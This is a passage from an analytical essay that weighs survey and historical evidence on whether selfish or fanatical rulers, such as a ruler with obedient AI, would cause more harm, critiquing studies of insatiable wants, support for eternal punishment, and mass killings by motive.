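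Participants could also have given the surplus away. Someone who wanted $10 million for himself and cared even slightly about malaria would have had a use for the rest, like the ruler in the earlier model who cares slightly about a cause. Participants were probably thinking about their own lives, as the question invited them to do. Taken literally, their answers imply that most people have no unlimited moral wants either. People who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, but they did not rank helping others any higher among their values.

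Some participants chose surprisingly small amounts. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* repeats the researchers' calculation that $1 million gives a 38-year-old who lives to 78 just $25,000 a year. That buys much more in India than in Britain, but a person could enjoy far more than it buys in either country. Some participants may simply have picked a number that sounded large.

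Money today also cannot buy another century of youth. Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked samples of 2,392 and 6,239 people about their ideal levels of longevity, intelligence and other good things. On average they wanted to live to 90, or to 120 if a pill could keep them young, according to The Swaddle's *Global study finds most people's ideal life is a happy medium*. This suggests that people's wants would be modest even with much better medicine. But a healthy person of 119 might well ask for more time, and a ruler could do so repeatedly.

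Economists often assume that new wants replace old ones as people grow richer. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno tested this with 16 years of representative US data on 11,865 people. They argue that an earlier analysis of the same data found insatiable wants only because it used highly selective subsets. CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* describes their trouble getting the work published. Editors and reviewers told them that insatiability is a founding principle of economics and that overturning it would take very strong evidence. The researchers answered that nobody had shown them strong evidence for it.

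### Whether happiness levels off

Research on happiness gives premise 1 less support. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in 1.7 million phone reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator.

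*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness plateaued only among the least happy 15–20% of people, at an income of about $100,000. The paper suggests that more money beyond that point does little to relieve miseries such as bereavement and depression. For people in the middle of the happiness range, happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, and for the happiest it rose even faster above $100,000.

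The effect is small, however. Median happiness differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. If the same trend continued, another five points would require an income of about $4 million a year, and the next five about $70 million. The logarithmic ruler, whose wants have no ceiling, follows the same curve. Nobody knows whether the trend continues that far, and it cannot continue forever on a 100-point scale.

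Happy people may also find it easier to earn money. Lotteries help separate cause from effect, because winners get rich by luck. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, compared Swedish winners of large prizes with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

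The best data on the very rich come from two commercial surveys of more than 4,000 millionaires in 17 countries. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) reports no gain in well-being from moderately greater wealth. Small differences appeared only above $8 million in one survey and $10 million in the other. In the second survey, average happiness across the wealth groups ranged from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10.

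Killingsworth later compared the life satisfaction of 33,000 American workers with that of millionaires and members of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. Low earners averaged just above 4 out of 7 and the wealthiest groups close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. But the data on the wealthy groups came from separate, earlier studies, so some of the difference may reflect who agreed to take part. The only earlier study of the very rich that Donnelly and colleagues cite covered 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list.

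The second millionaire survey also asked how much richer people would have to be to gain one point of happiness. About 37% said no increase would change their happiness, which could mean that they had enough or that no realistic sum would help. Another 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. Among those asked what it would take to reach a perfect 10, the most common answer was ten times their present wealth. These answers did not vary with how rich people already were, as one would expect if their wants were logarithmic.

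Many of the millionaires were probably wrong about how much happier more money would make them. People worth over $10 million had at least five times as much as those worth under $2 million, yet they were barely happier. A ruler acts on what he expects to enjoy, so he could go on seizing resources long after they had stopped making him any happier. Premise 1 needs his desires to level off as well as his enjoyment, but the millionaires' answers suggest that people can keep wanting more after their enjoyment has leveled off.

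### Who would create a hell

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met some further conditions. Participants gave the share of humanity they thought deserved extremely happy lives and the share they thought deserved unbearable pain forever, and one condition was that the two figures add up to no more than 110%.

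Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The other two were that the world should have a system that makes "deserving people" feel unbearable pain forever, and that the participant would create such a system if possible.

Because people often agree with statements they have hardly thought about, Althaus and colleagues also used a strict combined measure. To count, a participant had to:

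- agree with the statement, by giving it at least 5 out of 7
- choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain
- say that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever

| Statement | Agreed (US, UK) | Agreed (China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey) | Met combined measure (US, UK, Pakistan) | Met combined measure (China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey) |
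|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion does not seem to be the whole explanation, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics. The figures are still hard to trust. In Pakistan, 51% of participants agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. These percentages exclude the 87% of the Pakistani sample who failed the checks. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some participants may have thought of hell as a deterrent, and that others read quickly and meant only that they disliked evil people.

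The 1% threshold is also less demanding than it sounds. More than half of the participants gave at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, and a quarter gave at least 7%, or about 560 million. They probably did not picture anywhere near that many. As in the bird survey, participants may have paid little attention to scale and moved the slider a little way to express disgust.

The samples came from online panels and were not representative of their countries. On one panel, 39% of the American participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on another. If the six countries contributed equally, each had only about 180 participants, so a result of 12% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A stricter selection of 748 participants gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

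Agreement that we should create hell correlated at 0.25 with scores on a sadism scale that does not mention anyone deserving to suffer. It correlated at 0.26 to 0.37 with several items on fanaticism, most strongly with the view that society should always enforce the participant's core principles, whether or not other people agree. These correlations are modest, since even 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in participants' ranks. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would produce positive correlations among items like these even if the attitudes were unrelated.

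### Limits on greed and limits on punishment

Most people in the surveys set a limit on both greed and vengeance, so the results do not show a clean contrast between limited greed and unlimited vengeance. The minority who wanted as much money as possible (8–39%, depending on the country) was about as large as the minority who consistently endorsed creating hell (11–25%). China shows the predicted contrast most clearly. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* found that few people there had unlimited economic wants, but China was among the three countries with the highest support for eternal punishment.

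Participants had nothing to lose by asking for $100 billion or by endorsing eternal punishment, so turning down the money reveals more about them than endorsing the punishment does. They might have answered the punishment question differently if they had had to pay for the prison or watch people suffer in it. A ruler with obedient AI might have to do neither, so even casual support for eternal punishment could matter if it came from him.

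### Counting the world's fanatics

Althaus and colleagues estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or about 6–12% of humanity, hold fanatical views. They treat support for ideological violence as the best available sign of fanaticism and add up four groups to reach their estimate.

| Group | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 200–250 million | A 2023 US poll on Christian "dominion" over society, and 2008–09 polls in 19 African countries on violence against civilians |
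| Muslims | About 400 million | 2013 polls on executing people who leave Islam and on suicide bombing, and 2001–07 polls on the 9/11 attacks |
| Ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very little direct polling |
| Communists and the radical left | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of Chinese Communist Party members are true believers |

The groups total between 655 million and 1.1 billion people, which Althaus and colleagues reduce to allow for overlap. They call the result highly uncertain. Much of the polling is 10 to 20 years old, and the 2013 polls did not cover Saudi Arabia or Iran. People may also support violence more readily in a poll than in practice, or hide their support from the interviewer.

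The total depends even more on which question defines a fanatic. About 150 million Muslims said suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, while about 350 million supported the death penalty for leaving the religion. In the older polls, 7% of Muslims called the 9/11 attacks completely justified, and about 37% called them at least partly justified. Among today's 2 billion Muslims, those shares would be 140 million and 740 million. The American question about dominion does not mention violence, so it fits the chosen definition poorly.

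According to a Gallup figure from 2008–2010, about 760 million adults thought it was sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. This is only weak evidence for the total, because a person can believe that without having any doctrine, and a zealot who wants the state to do the killing might say it is never justified.

Most of these polls also test only one of the three traits in the essay's definition of a fanatic, and further questions could change the figures considerably. In the survey on hell, adding two conditions cut the Pakistani figure to about a fifth of its original size, and the American and British figures to about two-thirds. Similar cuts would reduce the worldwide estimate to 100–200 million or to 330–660 million. A definition based on closed-mindedness alone would raise it. In the same six-country survey, 19% of participants leaned against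 statements that, for example, people should consider evidence that contradicts their beliefs, and 19% of humanity is about 1.5 billion people.

### People who seek power

People with unlimited wants may be overrepresented among rulers. Bain and Bongiorno found that they tended to value power, success and independence, which are common reasons for seeking high office or building a large company. Suppose 20% of people want as much as they can get, and are five times as likely as others to compete for great power. They would then make up 56% of the competitors. The fivefold figure is invented, but it shows how a minority in a survey could be a majority among potential rulers. Age might partly offset this, since younger people were more likely to want the maximum and few heads of state are young.

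Selection could also favour people who want limitless punishment. Someone who thinks society should enforce his principles on everyone has a reason to seek power, and sadists may enjoy having it. If 12% of people would create a hell and they were three times as likely as others to compete for power, they would make up 29% of the competitors. This argument is more speculative than the one for greed, because the published correlations do not include ambition. Many people who endorse hell may not want power, and Althaus and colleagues expect most religious believers to consider creating a hell blasphemous.

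Nobody appears to have asked the same people both sets of questions, so it is unclear whether those who want $100 billion and those who would create a hell are mostly different people, or whether selection for power would tend to favour people who want both.

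## Counting mass killings by motive

History adds to the survey evidence by showing what fanatical and selfish rulers did when they had power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and colleagues, counts 116 events of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in all. The ten deadliest killed 181 million people, or 68% of the total, and Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of them.

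They also divided deaths by motive, using only events that killed more than 500,000 people. Of the 253 million deaths, they attributed 174 million (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones. The other 39 million (15%) fell in neither class. Even if all of these were counted as non-fanatical, fanatical actors would have caused more than twice as many deaths as non-fanatical ones.

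### How Althaus and colleagues assigned motives

An event in the top ten counts as fanatical if totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism was among its few most important causes. Althaus and colleagues describe these classifications as their "sense" of each case, and say that they are not historians and are unsure about many of them. The table shows nine of the ten events. Althaus and colleagues also class the tenth as fanatical.

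| Entry | Class | What the death toll covers |
|---|---|---|
| Taiping Rebellion, China | Fanatical (religious) | Over 20 million deaths, about half from direct violence and the rest from disease and starvation |
| Dungan Revolt, China | Fanatical | Also about half from direct violence; the total is especially uncertain |
| Second World War (three entries) | Fanatical | Intentional violence |
| Stalin's Soviet Union | Fanatical (communist) | Includes the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33, which Stalin seems to have worsened deliberately |
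| Mao's China | Fanatical (communist) | Leaves out the Great Leap famine |
| Leopold's Congo | Non-fanatical (greed) | Includes disease and starvation |
| First World War | Non-fanatical (rivalry between states) | Intentional violence |

The weakness of this method is that an atrocity can have several main causes at once. According to the essay, power-seeking and competition were present in essentially all atrocities. Someone counting how many of the ten had ambition as a main cause might therefore count all ten, and could present the same deaths as evidence against ambitious rulers.

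Suppose ideology caused some of the 174 million deaths, and ambition, fear and grievance caused the rest. Ideology would then have caused most of the 253 million deaths only if it caused more than about 73% of the 174 million. If it caused half of those, it would account for 87 million deaths, or 34% of the 253 million.

The non-fanatical class also includes events that weren't driven by a ruler's selfishness, such as the First World War, which is there because great powers were competing. Among the ten worst events, only Leopold's Congo is a clear case of the selfish ruler in the original argument. The count is therefore stronger evidence that fanatics are dangerous than that they are more dangerous than selfish rulers. It also doesn't account for how many rulers of each kind there were or how many people they governed, which statistical studies of regimes try to do.

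Most of the fanatical killing also took place under totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly all of private life. These governments account for 153 million deaths, 138 million of which are also classed as fanatical. Althaus and colleagues think the ideology usually came first, since Hitler, Lenin and Mao all held violent doctrines years before they took power. That is a reason to think the doctrines led to the regimes. But this overlap makes it hard to tell how much harm the same people would have done under a government that could restrain them.

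### Famines and intended deaths

Althaus and colleagues try to count only intended deaths, for two reasons. First, intended deaths show what people want for its own sake. Most deaths since 1800 were from disease, hunger or old age, and they show little about anyone's values. Second, by premise 3 of the argument, if most future harm will be deliberate, past deliberate harm is the best guide to it.

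This rule excludes two of the largest disasters of the period, the famines in British India and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. The Indian famines killed about 25–30 million people. Colonial rule and a doctrine of leaving markets alone worsened the effects of drought, but officials did not set out to starve anyone. Althaus and colleagues regard the Great Leap deaths as unintended too. The table shows how the results change if we add 27 million deaths for India, 30 million for the Great Leap, or both.

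| Deaths added to the 253 million | Fanatical share | Non-fanatical share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 16% |
| India, as non-fanatical | 62% | 24% |
| Great Leap, as fanatical | 72% | 14% |
| India as non-fanatical, Great Leap as fanatical | 66% | 22% |
| Both as non-fanatical | 56% | 31% |
| Both as fanatical | 75% | 13% |

The fanatical share stays above half in every row. The fourth row is probably the most natural reading, and its result is close to the original. Someone could defend the last row by calling faith in free markets an ideology too, but the colonial officials who held it did not regard hungry peasants as evil.

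One critic suggested that the method was circular, because it includes only intentional killings and is then used to show that fanatics were responsible. Althaus and colleagues replied that people also kill intentionally for land, profit or strategic advantage, and that two of their ten worst cases are non-fanatical. The reply is correct, since a list of intentional killings could have consisted mostly of killings for plunder.

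But counting only intended deaths can still favour their conclusion. A zealot who wants a group of people gone kills them on purpose, whereas a selfish ruler more often lets people die because saving them would require him to give something up. The rule therefore includes most of the harm zealots do and excludes much of the harm selfish rulers do, which is a serious omission when comparing the two.

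Unintended deaths can also reveal what a ruler values. If he could have saved a million people by giving up a small part of his revenue and chose not to, their lives mattered very little to him. Althaus and colleagues ask why anyone who counts famines should not also count pandemics, cancer and ageing. One answer is to count only the deaths that a ruler caused or could have prevented cheaply. This would include famine deaths that a government could have prevented in 1877 by buying grain, but exclude deaths from ageing, which nobody could have prevented then.

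Better technology does not make this kind of indifference harmless, since a ruler with no kindness might let people die even if saving them took almost no resources. Premise 3 is therefore a good reason to ignore deaths from ignorance, but a weaker reason to ignore deaths from neglect.

Althaus and colleagues apply the rule loosely where records are poor, which does not always help their case. They include deaths from starvation and disease in the tolls for Leopold's Congo, which is non-fanatical, and for the two Chinese rebellions. Removing 10 million indirect deaths from the Taiping Rebellion would lower the fanatical share only from 69% to 67%.

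Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm. Althaus and colleagues note that North Korea has killed "only" a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, while keeping most of its 26 million inhabitants in misery. Death tolls likewise understate the harm of slavery, which slaveholders practised mainly for profit and which ruined the lives of many people who survived it.

### Dates, groupings and independent cases

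The claim that eight of the ten worst atrocities were fanatical is based on counting the Second World War as three events. If we merge the three, six of the remaining eight entries are fanatical and two smaller events enter the top ten, so the total could be anything from six to eight. Merging them would not change the shares of deaths, so those shares are a better summary than the number of entries.

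Adjusting for population makes little difference. The world had about 1 billion people in 1800 and 3.7 billion in the 1970s, so an earlier event killed a larger share of humanity than a later one with the same death toll. Scaled to today's population, the Taiping Rebellion would have killed about 150 million people. Althaus and colleagues expect that the adjustment would bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the fanatical entries to seven. Those wars killed about 6 million people and owed more to rivalry between great powers than to fanaticism.

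The starting date matters more. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed over 15 million people, mostly before 1800, and estimates for the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries range from about 30 million to 57 million. Adding 30 million slave-trade deaths and the full range of Mongol estimates as non-fanatical killings lowers the fanatical share to between 51% and 56%. An earlier start would also include religious wars, such as the Thirty Years' War, which would raise the fanatical share. The slave trades might not pass the test of intent, because traders lost money whenever a captive died.

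There are few cases to learn from, whatever the dates. Even if the ten worst events were a random sample of independent cases, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true proportion anywhere between 44% and 97%. The cases were not independent. The Dungan Revolt began while the Qing dynasty was still fighting the Taiping rebels. Mao's party grew with Soviet help and copied many Soviet institutions. The First World War helped bring the Bolsheviks to power and left the resentment that Hitler exploited.

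Grouping the named entries into connected histories gives roughly three fanatical cases (the Qing rebellions, the Second World War and the two communist regimes) and two non-fanatical ones. Three out of five is compatible with a true proportion anywhere from 15% to 95%. The grouping is debatable, but five cases are too few for a precise estimate of how dangerous the next fanatic would be.

The same few dictators also serve as evidence for a rival explanation. In an earlier essay, Althaus and Baumann linked some of history's greatest catastrophes to dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits. Since Hitler, Stalin and Mao were fanatics as well, we cannot tell from their death tolls whether fanaticism or these traits did more harm. The evidence is also better for some cases than for others. *The Killing Fields of Jiangnan*, a chapter in *The Cambridge World History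 of Genocide*, calls the Taiping Rebellion perhaps the bloodiest civil war in history, but adds that genocide scholars have largely neglected it.

### Conquest, grievance and imbalance of power

A critic commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that conquerors do not need an ideology. On this view, the Mongols wanted an empire and did not think their enemies were evil, so eliminating fanaticism would prevent another Hitler but not another Genghis Khan.

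Althaus and colleagues replied that some historians think Genghis came to believe the supreme deity Tengri had destined him to rule, and that he treated anyone who denied his right to world power as an enemy. They also argued that the wand might have prevented or reduced eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, which would be enough to justify using it. Finally, they argued that a pure conqueror would have no reason to torture anyone forever and might be willing to bargain.

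The reply about Tengri is the weakest. The critic pointed out that the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. Atwood's *Validation by Holiness or Sovereignty* treats this toleration as a political theology in which the followers of different religions all prayed to the same heaven. So the Mongols may have had a doctrine, but it did not divide people into the sacred and the irredeemably evil, and a city could usually save itself by submitting. By the essay's definition, Genghis was at most a partial fanatic, but his armies killed on the scale of the worst fanatical regimes.

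The reply about torture is more persuasive, but it concerns what such rulers would do with unlimited power rather than how many people they have killed. A conqueror might stop killing once everyone had submitted, whereas some fanatics would not be free to start until then.

The critic also argued that grievances would have led to just as many deaths without ideology, citing Chinese rebels' real grievances against the Qing and Germany's resentment of its treatment after the First World War. The critic blamed ideology mainly for killings that were useless even to the regime, such as Stalin's Great Purge. Althaus and colleagues accept that no single factor explains any atrocity, but think that the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution would plausibly not have happened without fanaticism.

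Perhaps 8 million people died in those three examples, about 5% of the 174 million deaths in the fanatical class. Ideology surely shaped much more of the killing than that, including Germany's war in the east. The number of people who would have lived if nobody had been a fanatic lies somewhere between 8 million and 174 million, but the count does not show where. Ambition and ideology may also work together. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) models atrocities as attempts to gain territory, and in its model hostility between groups makes these attempts more likely.

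The critic's own explanation was imbalance of power. The Mongols had a superior way of fighting, and European colonisers had far better technology than the people they conquered. On this view, the best protection is to give potential victims the means to fight back, whatever their attackers believe. Althaus and colleagues replied that the opposite is true. Wars are most destructive between equals, because a much weaker side gives in or loses quickly, and the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no rival, were among the most peaceful in modern history.

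A single period under one dominant democracy is weak evidence, and the Rwandan genocide of 1994 happened during it. The two sides are also partly discussing different kinds of death. Soldiers die in the largest numbers when armies are evenly matched, as in the First World War, while massacres usually require victims who cannot defend themselves, as in the Congo and the Holocaust. A ruler with obedient machines would pose a much greater danger of massacre than of mass battle deaths.

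An imbalance of power explains how a ruler can kill, but not why he wants to. The argument about zealots and egoists assumes that both have the same power, so it could be correct even if the critic is right about the past. The critic's strongest argument is for ensuring that people can resist even a benevolent ruler, because they will be safer if he changes or has a worse successor.

### Indonesia and the meaning of "fanatical"

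In 1965–66, the Indonesian army and allied civilian groups killed between 500,000 and 1 million people they accused of being communists. Western governments encouraged the killings, and the United States supplied intelligence. In an online discussion of the essay, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology cited this as evidence that people who consider themselves liberal and rational can also support mass killing.

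Althaus and colleagues agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but they attributed the killings largely to "fanatical anti-communism", which divided the world into good and evil, dehumanised its enemies and permitted any means of defeating them. They thought the liberal states that helped had betrayed their own principles. Other participants answered that communists say the same about Stalin. Althaus and colleagues saw an important difference, because democracies had to hide their actions from their own legislatures and voters, and later released the documents, whereas one-party rule and the suppression of class enemies were part of the Leninist plan.

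That difference is real, but it concerns which political system corrects its mistakes, not whether the killers were fanatics. Some of them probably were, but it is less clear that the foreign officials who helped them were certain of a doctrine and hated communists as irredeemably evil. Those officials may have wanted an advantage over a rival power, the kind of motive that puts the First World War in the non-fanatical class.

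How Indonesia is classified hardly affects the totals, since a million deaths is 0.4% of 253 million, but the reasoning for calling it fanatical could extend to other cases. Anti-communism is not one of the three ideologies that Althaus and colleagues used to classify the ten worst atrocities. If it counts because its supporters saw a struggle between good and evil, the patriotism of 1914 or the racism of Leopold's agents might count too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* already describes fervent nationalism and colonial racism as forms of fanaticism that partly drove the two cases it classifies as non-fanatical. With a slightly looser standard, all ten would be fanatical, and no atrocity could count as evidence against the theory.

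A broad category also weakens the practical advice based on it. If officials of a liberal democracy can become fanatics when they face a frightening enemy, keeping AI from theocrats and communist parties would not be enough. In a stricter test, historians would rate each event on the same scale for all three marks of fanaticism and for greed, ambition and fear, without knowing which theory the ratings would test. They would need to rely on what the leaders said and did before the killing began, because almost everyone who orders a massacre later claims to have had a cause.

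## Statistical studies of which regimes kill

Death tolls leave out rulers who could have killed but did not. Political scientists have included these rulers by comparing states that committed mass killings since the Second World War with states that did not.

### Exclusionary ideologies in states that collapse

*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) examines 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or its armed rivals tried to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group. Harff looked for what set these crises apart from the other 91, so Rwanda was compared with other countries in crisis rather than with a country as stable as Canada. Harff set no minimum death toll and counted the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran as genocide.

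Harff calls an ideology *exclusionary* if it sets out an overriding purpose that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. When the rulers held such an ideology, the odds that a crisis would lead to mass killing were 2.55 times as high, after allowing for five other risk factors. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) In a crisis with none of the six risk factors, Harff's model gives a 2.8% chance of mass killing. An exclusionary ideology alone raises this to about 7%, and all six factors together raise it to 90%.

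The estimate for ideology is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.07 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 7, so the data are only just compatible with no effect. Ideology also doesn't stand out from the other factors. Autocracy multiplied the odds by 3.5 and an earlier mass killing by 3.4, while low foreign trade and rule by an ethnic minority each multiplied them by about 2.6. Hazlett (2011) re-tested Harff's model in *New Lessons Learned?* and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments.

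Harff's category is also much broader than fanaticism. It includes strict Marxist-Leninist regimes, states governed by Islamic law, rigidly anticommunist juntas and governments that preached ethnic superiority. Turkey and Egypt qualified because they kept religious movements out of politics. East Germany and Saudi Arabia also qualified, but neither is on Harff's list of mass killings. If the milder ideologies in the category are less dangerous, the effect of fanaticism alone could be larger than 2.55.

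### Revolutionaries and coup leaders

In *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016), Nam Kyu Kim compared individual leaders in 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. Kim counted a leader as revolutionary if he led a movement that took power through force or mass protest and then radically changed at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, the role of religion and the official ideology. Stalin meets this definition as a senior leader of the Russian Revolution, but Khrushchev, who fought in the Red Army as a young man, does not.

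Revolutionary leaders held power in 13% of the years in the data and started 17 of the 41 mass killings. About two mass killings began per 100 years of revolutionary rule, compared with 0.8 under leaders who had seized power in other ways, such as coups, and 0.3 under leaders who had taken office by the normal rules. After controlling for war, income, political instability and other factors, Kim estimated that a revolutionary leader had a 1.3% chance of starting a mass killing in a given year, about four times the chance for other leaders.

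Kim then divided the revolutionaries by whether they held an exclusionary ideology, using an updated version of Harff's measure. The figures below are calculated from the coefficients and standard errors.

| Type of leader | Odds of starting a mass killing, relative to leaders who took office normally | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary with an exclusionary ideology | 7.5 | 2.6 to 21 |
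| Revolutionary without one | 1.8 | 0.7 to 5.0 |
| Seized power without a revolution | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.8 |

Coup leaders are the closest group in these data to selfish rulers, since they took power by force but didn't try to remake society. Some surely had a cause, and others may have acted to protect the army's interests, but the table still fits the view that ideologues are more dangerous than people who merely want power. The difference between the two kinds of revolutionary is statistically significant (p = 0.026), so a violent or irregular route to power doesn't seem to explain everything.

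But revolutionaries differ from other leaders in more than their beliefs. People who survive a revolution tend to tolerate risk, have often learned that violence works, and may command a loyal and disciplined organisation. Kim acknowledges that the study can't determine how much each of these contributes. The ideological split suggests that beliefs matter, but the most ruthless revolutionaries may also be the most attracted to harsh doctrines.

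Kim had more success in ruling out the chaos that follows a revolution as the whole explanation. The risk of mass killing was high in revolutionary leaders' first few years in power, but it was also high when they had ruled for ten to 25 years. It was still low in absolute terms, since at most 17 of the 85 revolutionary leaders started a mass killing.

### Guerrilla wars and the fear of enemies

Governments also kill civilians to win wars. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. The risk rose greatly when the guerrillas had strong local support or posed a major military threat. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often depend on local people for food, shelter and information, so a government may attack those people instead. In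 a related chapter, Huth and Valentino define mass killing as at least 50,000 intentional deaths within five years, a far higher threshold than Harff's.

On this account, a ruler who can't beat an enemy any other way may order a massacre even if he has neither greed nor a doctrine. A ruler with overwhelming power would therefore be less dangerous, because he could defeat guerrillas without killing the villagers who feed them.

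The explanation doesn't fit every case. Van der Maat's *Genocidal Consolidation* reports that about 40% of episodes of mass violence, including those in Rwanda and Cambodia, took place in areas the perpetrators already controlled securely. Other researchers have explained such cases by the leaders' ideology, but van der Maat argues that leaders turn to mass violence to overcome rivals within their own elite. So even killing that has no military purpose may help a ruler keep power.

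In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that perpetrators usually believe they are protecting their country or movement, and calculate how to do it. In his account, ideology shapes whom they see as a threat and which responses they consider legitimate or effective. It can also influence people who don't believe it, because they expect their colleagues and superiors to act on it. He thinks most perpetrators are neither "true believers", who kill because of their doctrine, nor "cynics", who kill for advantage and use doctrine as an excuse, although scholars have often contrasted these two types. He applies this account to Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War, the civil war in Guatemala and the Rwandan genocide.

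If Leader Maynard is right, evidence that killing is strategic doesn't show that ideology is unimportant. Two governments facing the same rebels might respond differently because one regards the surrounding villagers as citizens and the other as part of the enemy. Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, said long after the Cambodian genocide that the regime had failed because "the enemy's spies attacked and sabotaged us from the start".

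Whether great power would make such a ruler less dangerous depends on the source of his fears. If he kills because real enemies threaten him, he should have less reason to kill once he is secure. But if his doctrine leads him to believe that hidden enemies are everywhere, even an army of machines will not reassure him. Kim tested whether revolutionary leaders were especially likely to start mass killings during civil or international wars, and found no clear evidence that they were. This weakly suggests that their sense of threat did not depend on the actual danger, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

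### Killing for a larger share of the wealth

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents a model in which nobody has an ideology. It applies to countries that earn *rents*, meaning income from oil, gas, diamonds or other resources that takes little labour to produce.

1. Two groups live in a country, and one of them controls the government. Each decides whether to fight and how hard.
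2. The fighting determines which group holds power.
3. The winner has to give the other group a minimum share of public spending, and this share depends on the other group's size.
4. The winner can therefore keep more of the rents by killing members of the other group, but it loses what those people would have produced.

Suppose a country of 10 million people earns $10 billion a year from oil. The ruling group has 6 million members and must divide the oil money in proportion to population, so it receives $6 billion. If it kills 2 million of its 4 million opponents, it makes up three-quarters of the survivors and receives $7.5 billion. If each victim had been paying the ruling group $500 a year in taxes, the group loses $1 billion in taxes and ends up $500 million a year better off. If each had been paying $1,000, it ends up $500 million a year worse off. These numbers are invented, but they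 illustrate why the model predicts more killing where rents are large and labour is unproductive. They also illustrate why an obligation to share can be dangerous, since a government that could keep all the oil money anyway would gain nothing from the massacre.

In the 2010 version of *Strategic Mass Killings*, the relative size of the two groups affects which of them would massacre the other if it won. When one group is much larger, sometimes only that group wants to commit a massacre, and the smaller one fights harder to avoid defeat. In a polarised society, either each group would massacre the other if it won, in which case both fight harder, or neither would.

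Esteban and colleagues tested the model on data for whole countries and for separate ethnic groups, and confirmed that oil, gas and diamonds play a role in mass killing. Kim found that each doubling of a country's oil income per person went with about 18% higher odds of mass killing, after controlling for overall income, war and other factors. Without these controls, there was almost no relationship.

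These results count against the idea that oil wealth soon satisfies the groups that control it. But they don't prove that greed is the motive, because oil rents also pay for armies and make power more valuable to people who want it for a cause. The model concerns the interests of a large group. A single ruler whose wants had stopped growing would gain little from another $1.5 billion. If he had machines to do the work and nobody could make him share, he would neither lose labour nor gain income by killing people.

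### Oil and revolutionary governments

If the argument about zealots is right, extra resources should increase the danger from ideological rulers more than the danger from other rulers. The closest test is the political scientist Jeff Colgan's work on oil and war. Oil money resembles the wealth that advanced AI might produce, because a government can collect it without most people's cooperation.

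*Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) covers 1945 to 2001 and defines a *petrostate* as a country whose net oil exports bring in at least 10% of its economic output. It measures aggression by how often a state starts a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Petrostates started such disputes at a rate 94% higher than other states, but were targeted at a rate only 30% higher. So the link between oil and conflict doesn't come mainly from other countries trying to seize the oil.

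Colgan argues that oil has two opposite effects on a leader's willingness to go to war. It pays for weapons and buys political support at home, so he is less likely to lose power if a war goes badly. But it also gives him more to lose, since a war can interrupt exports and foreign governments can freeze his overseas assets. Which effect is stronger depends on what the leader wants. Revolutions tend to bring ambitious risk-takers to power and remove the institutions that might restrain them, so Colgan expected oil to make revolutionary governments more aggressive and to have little effect on others.

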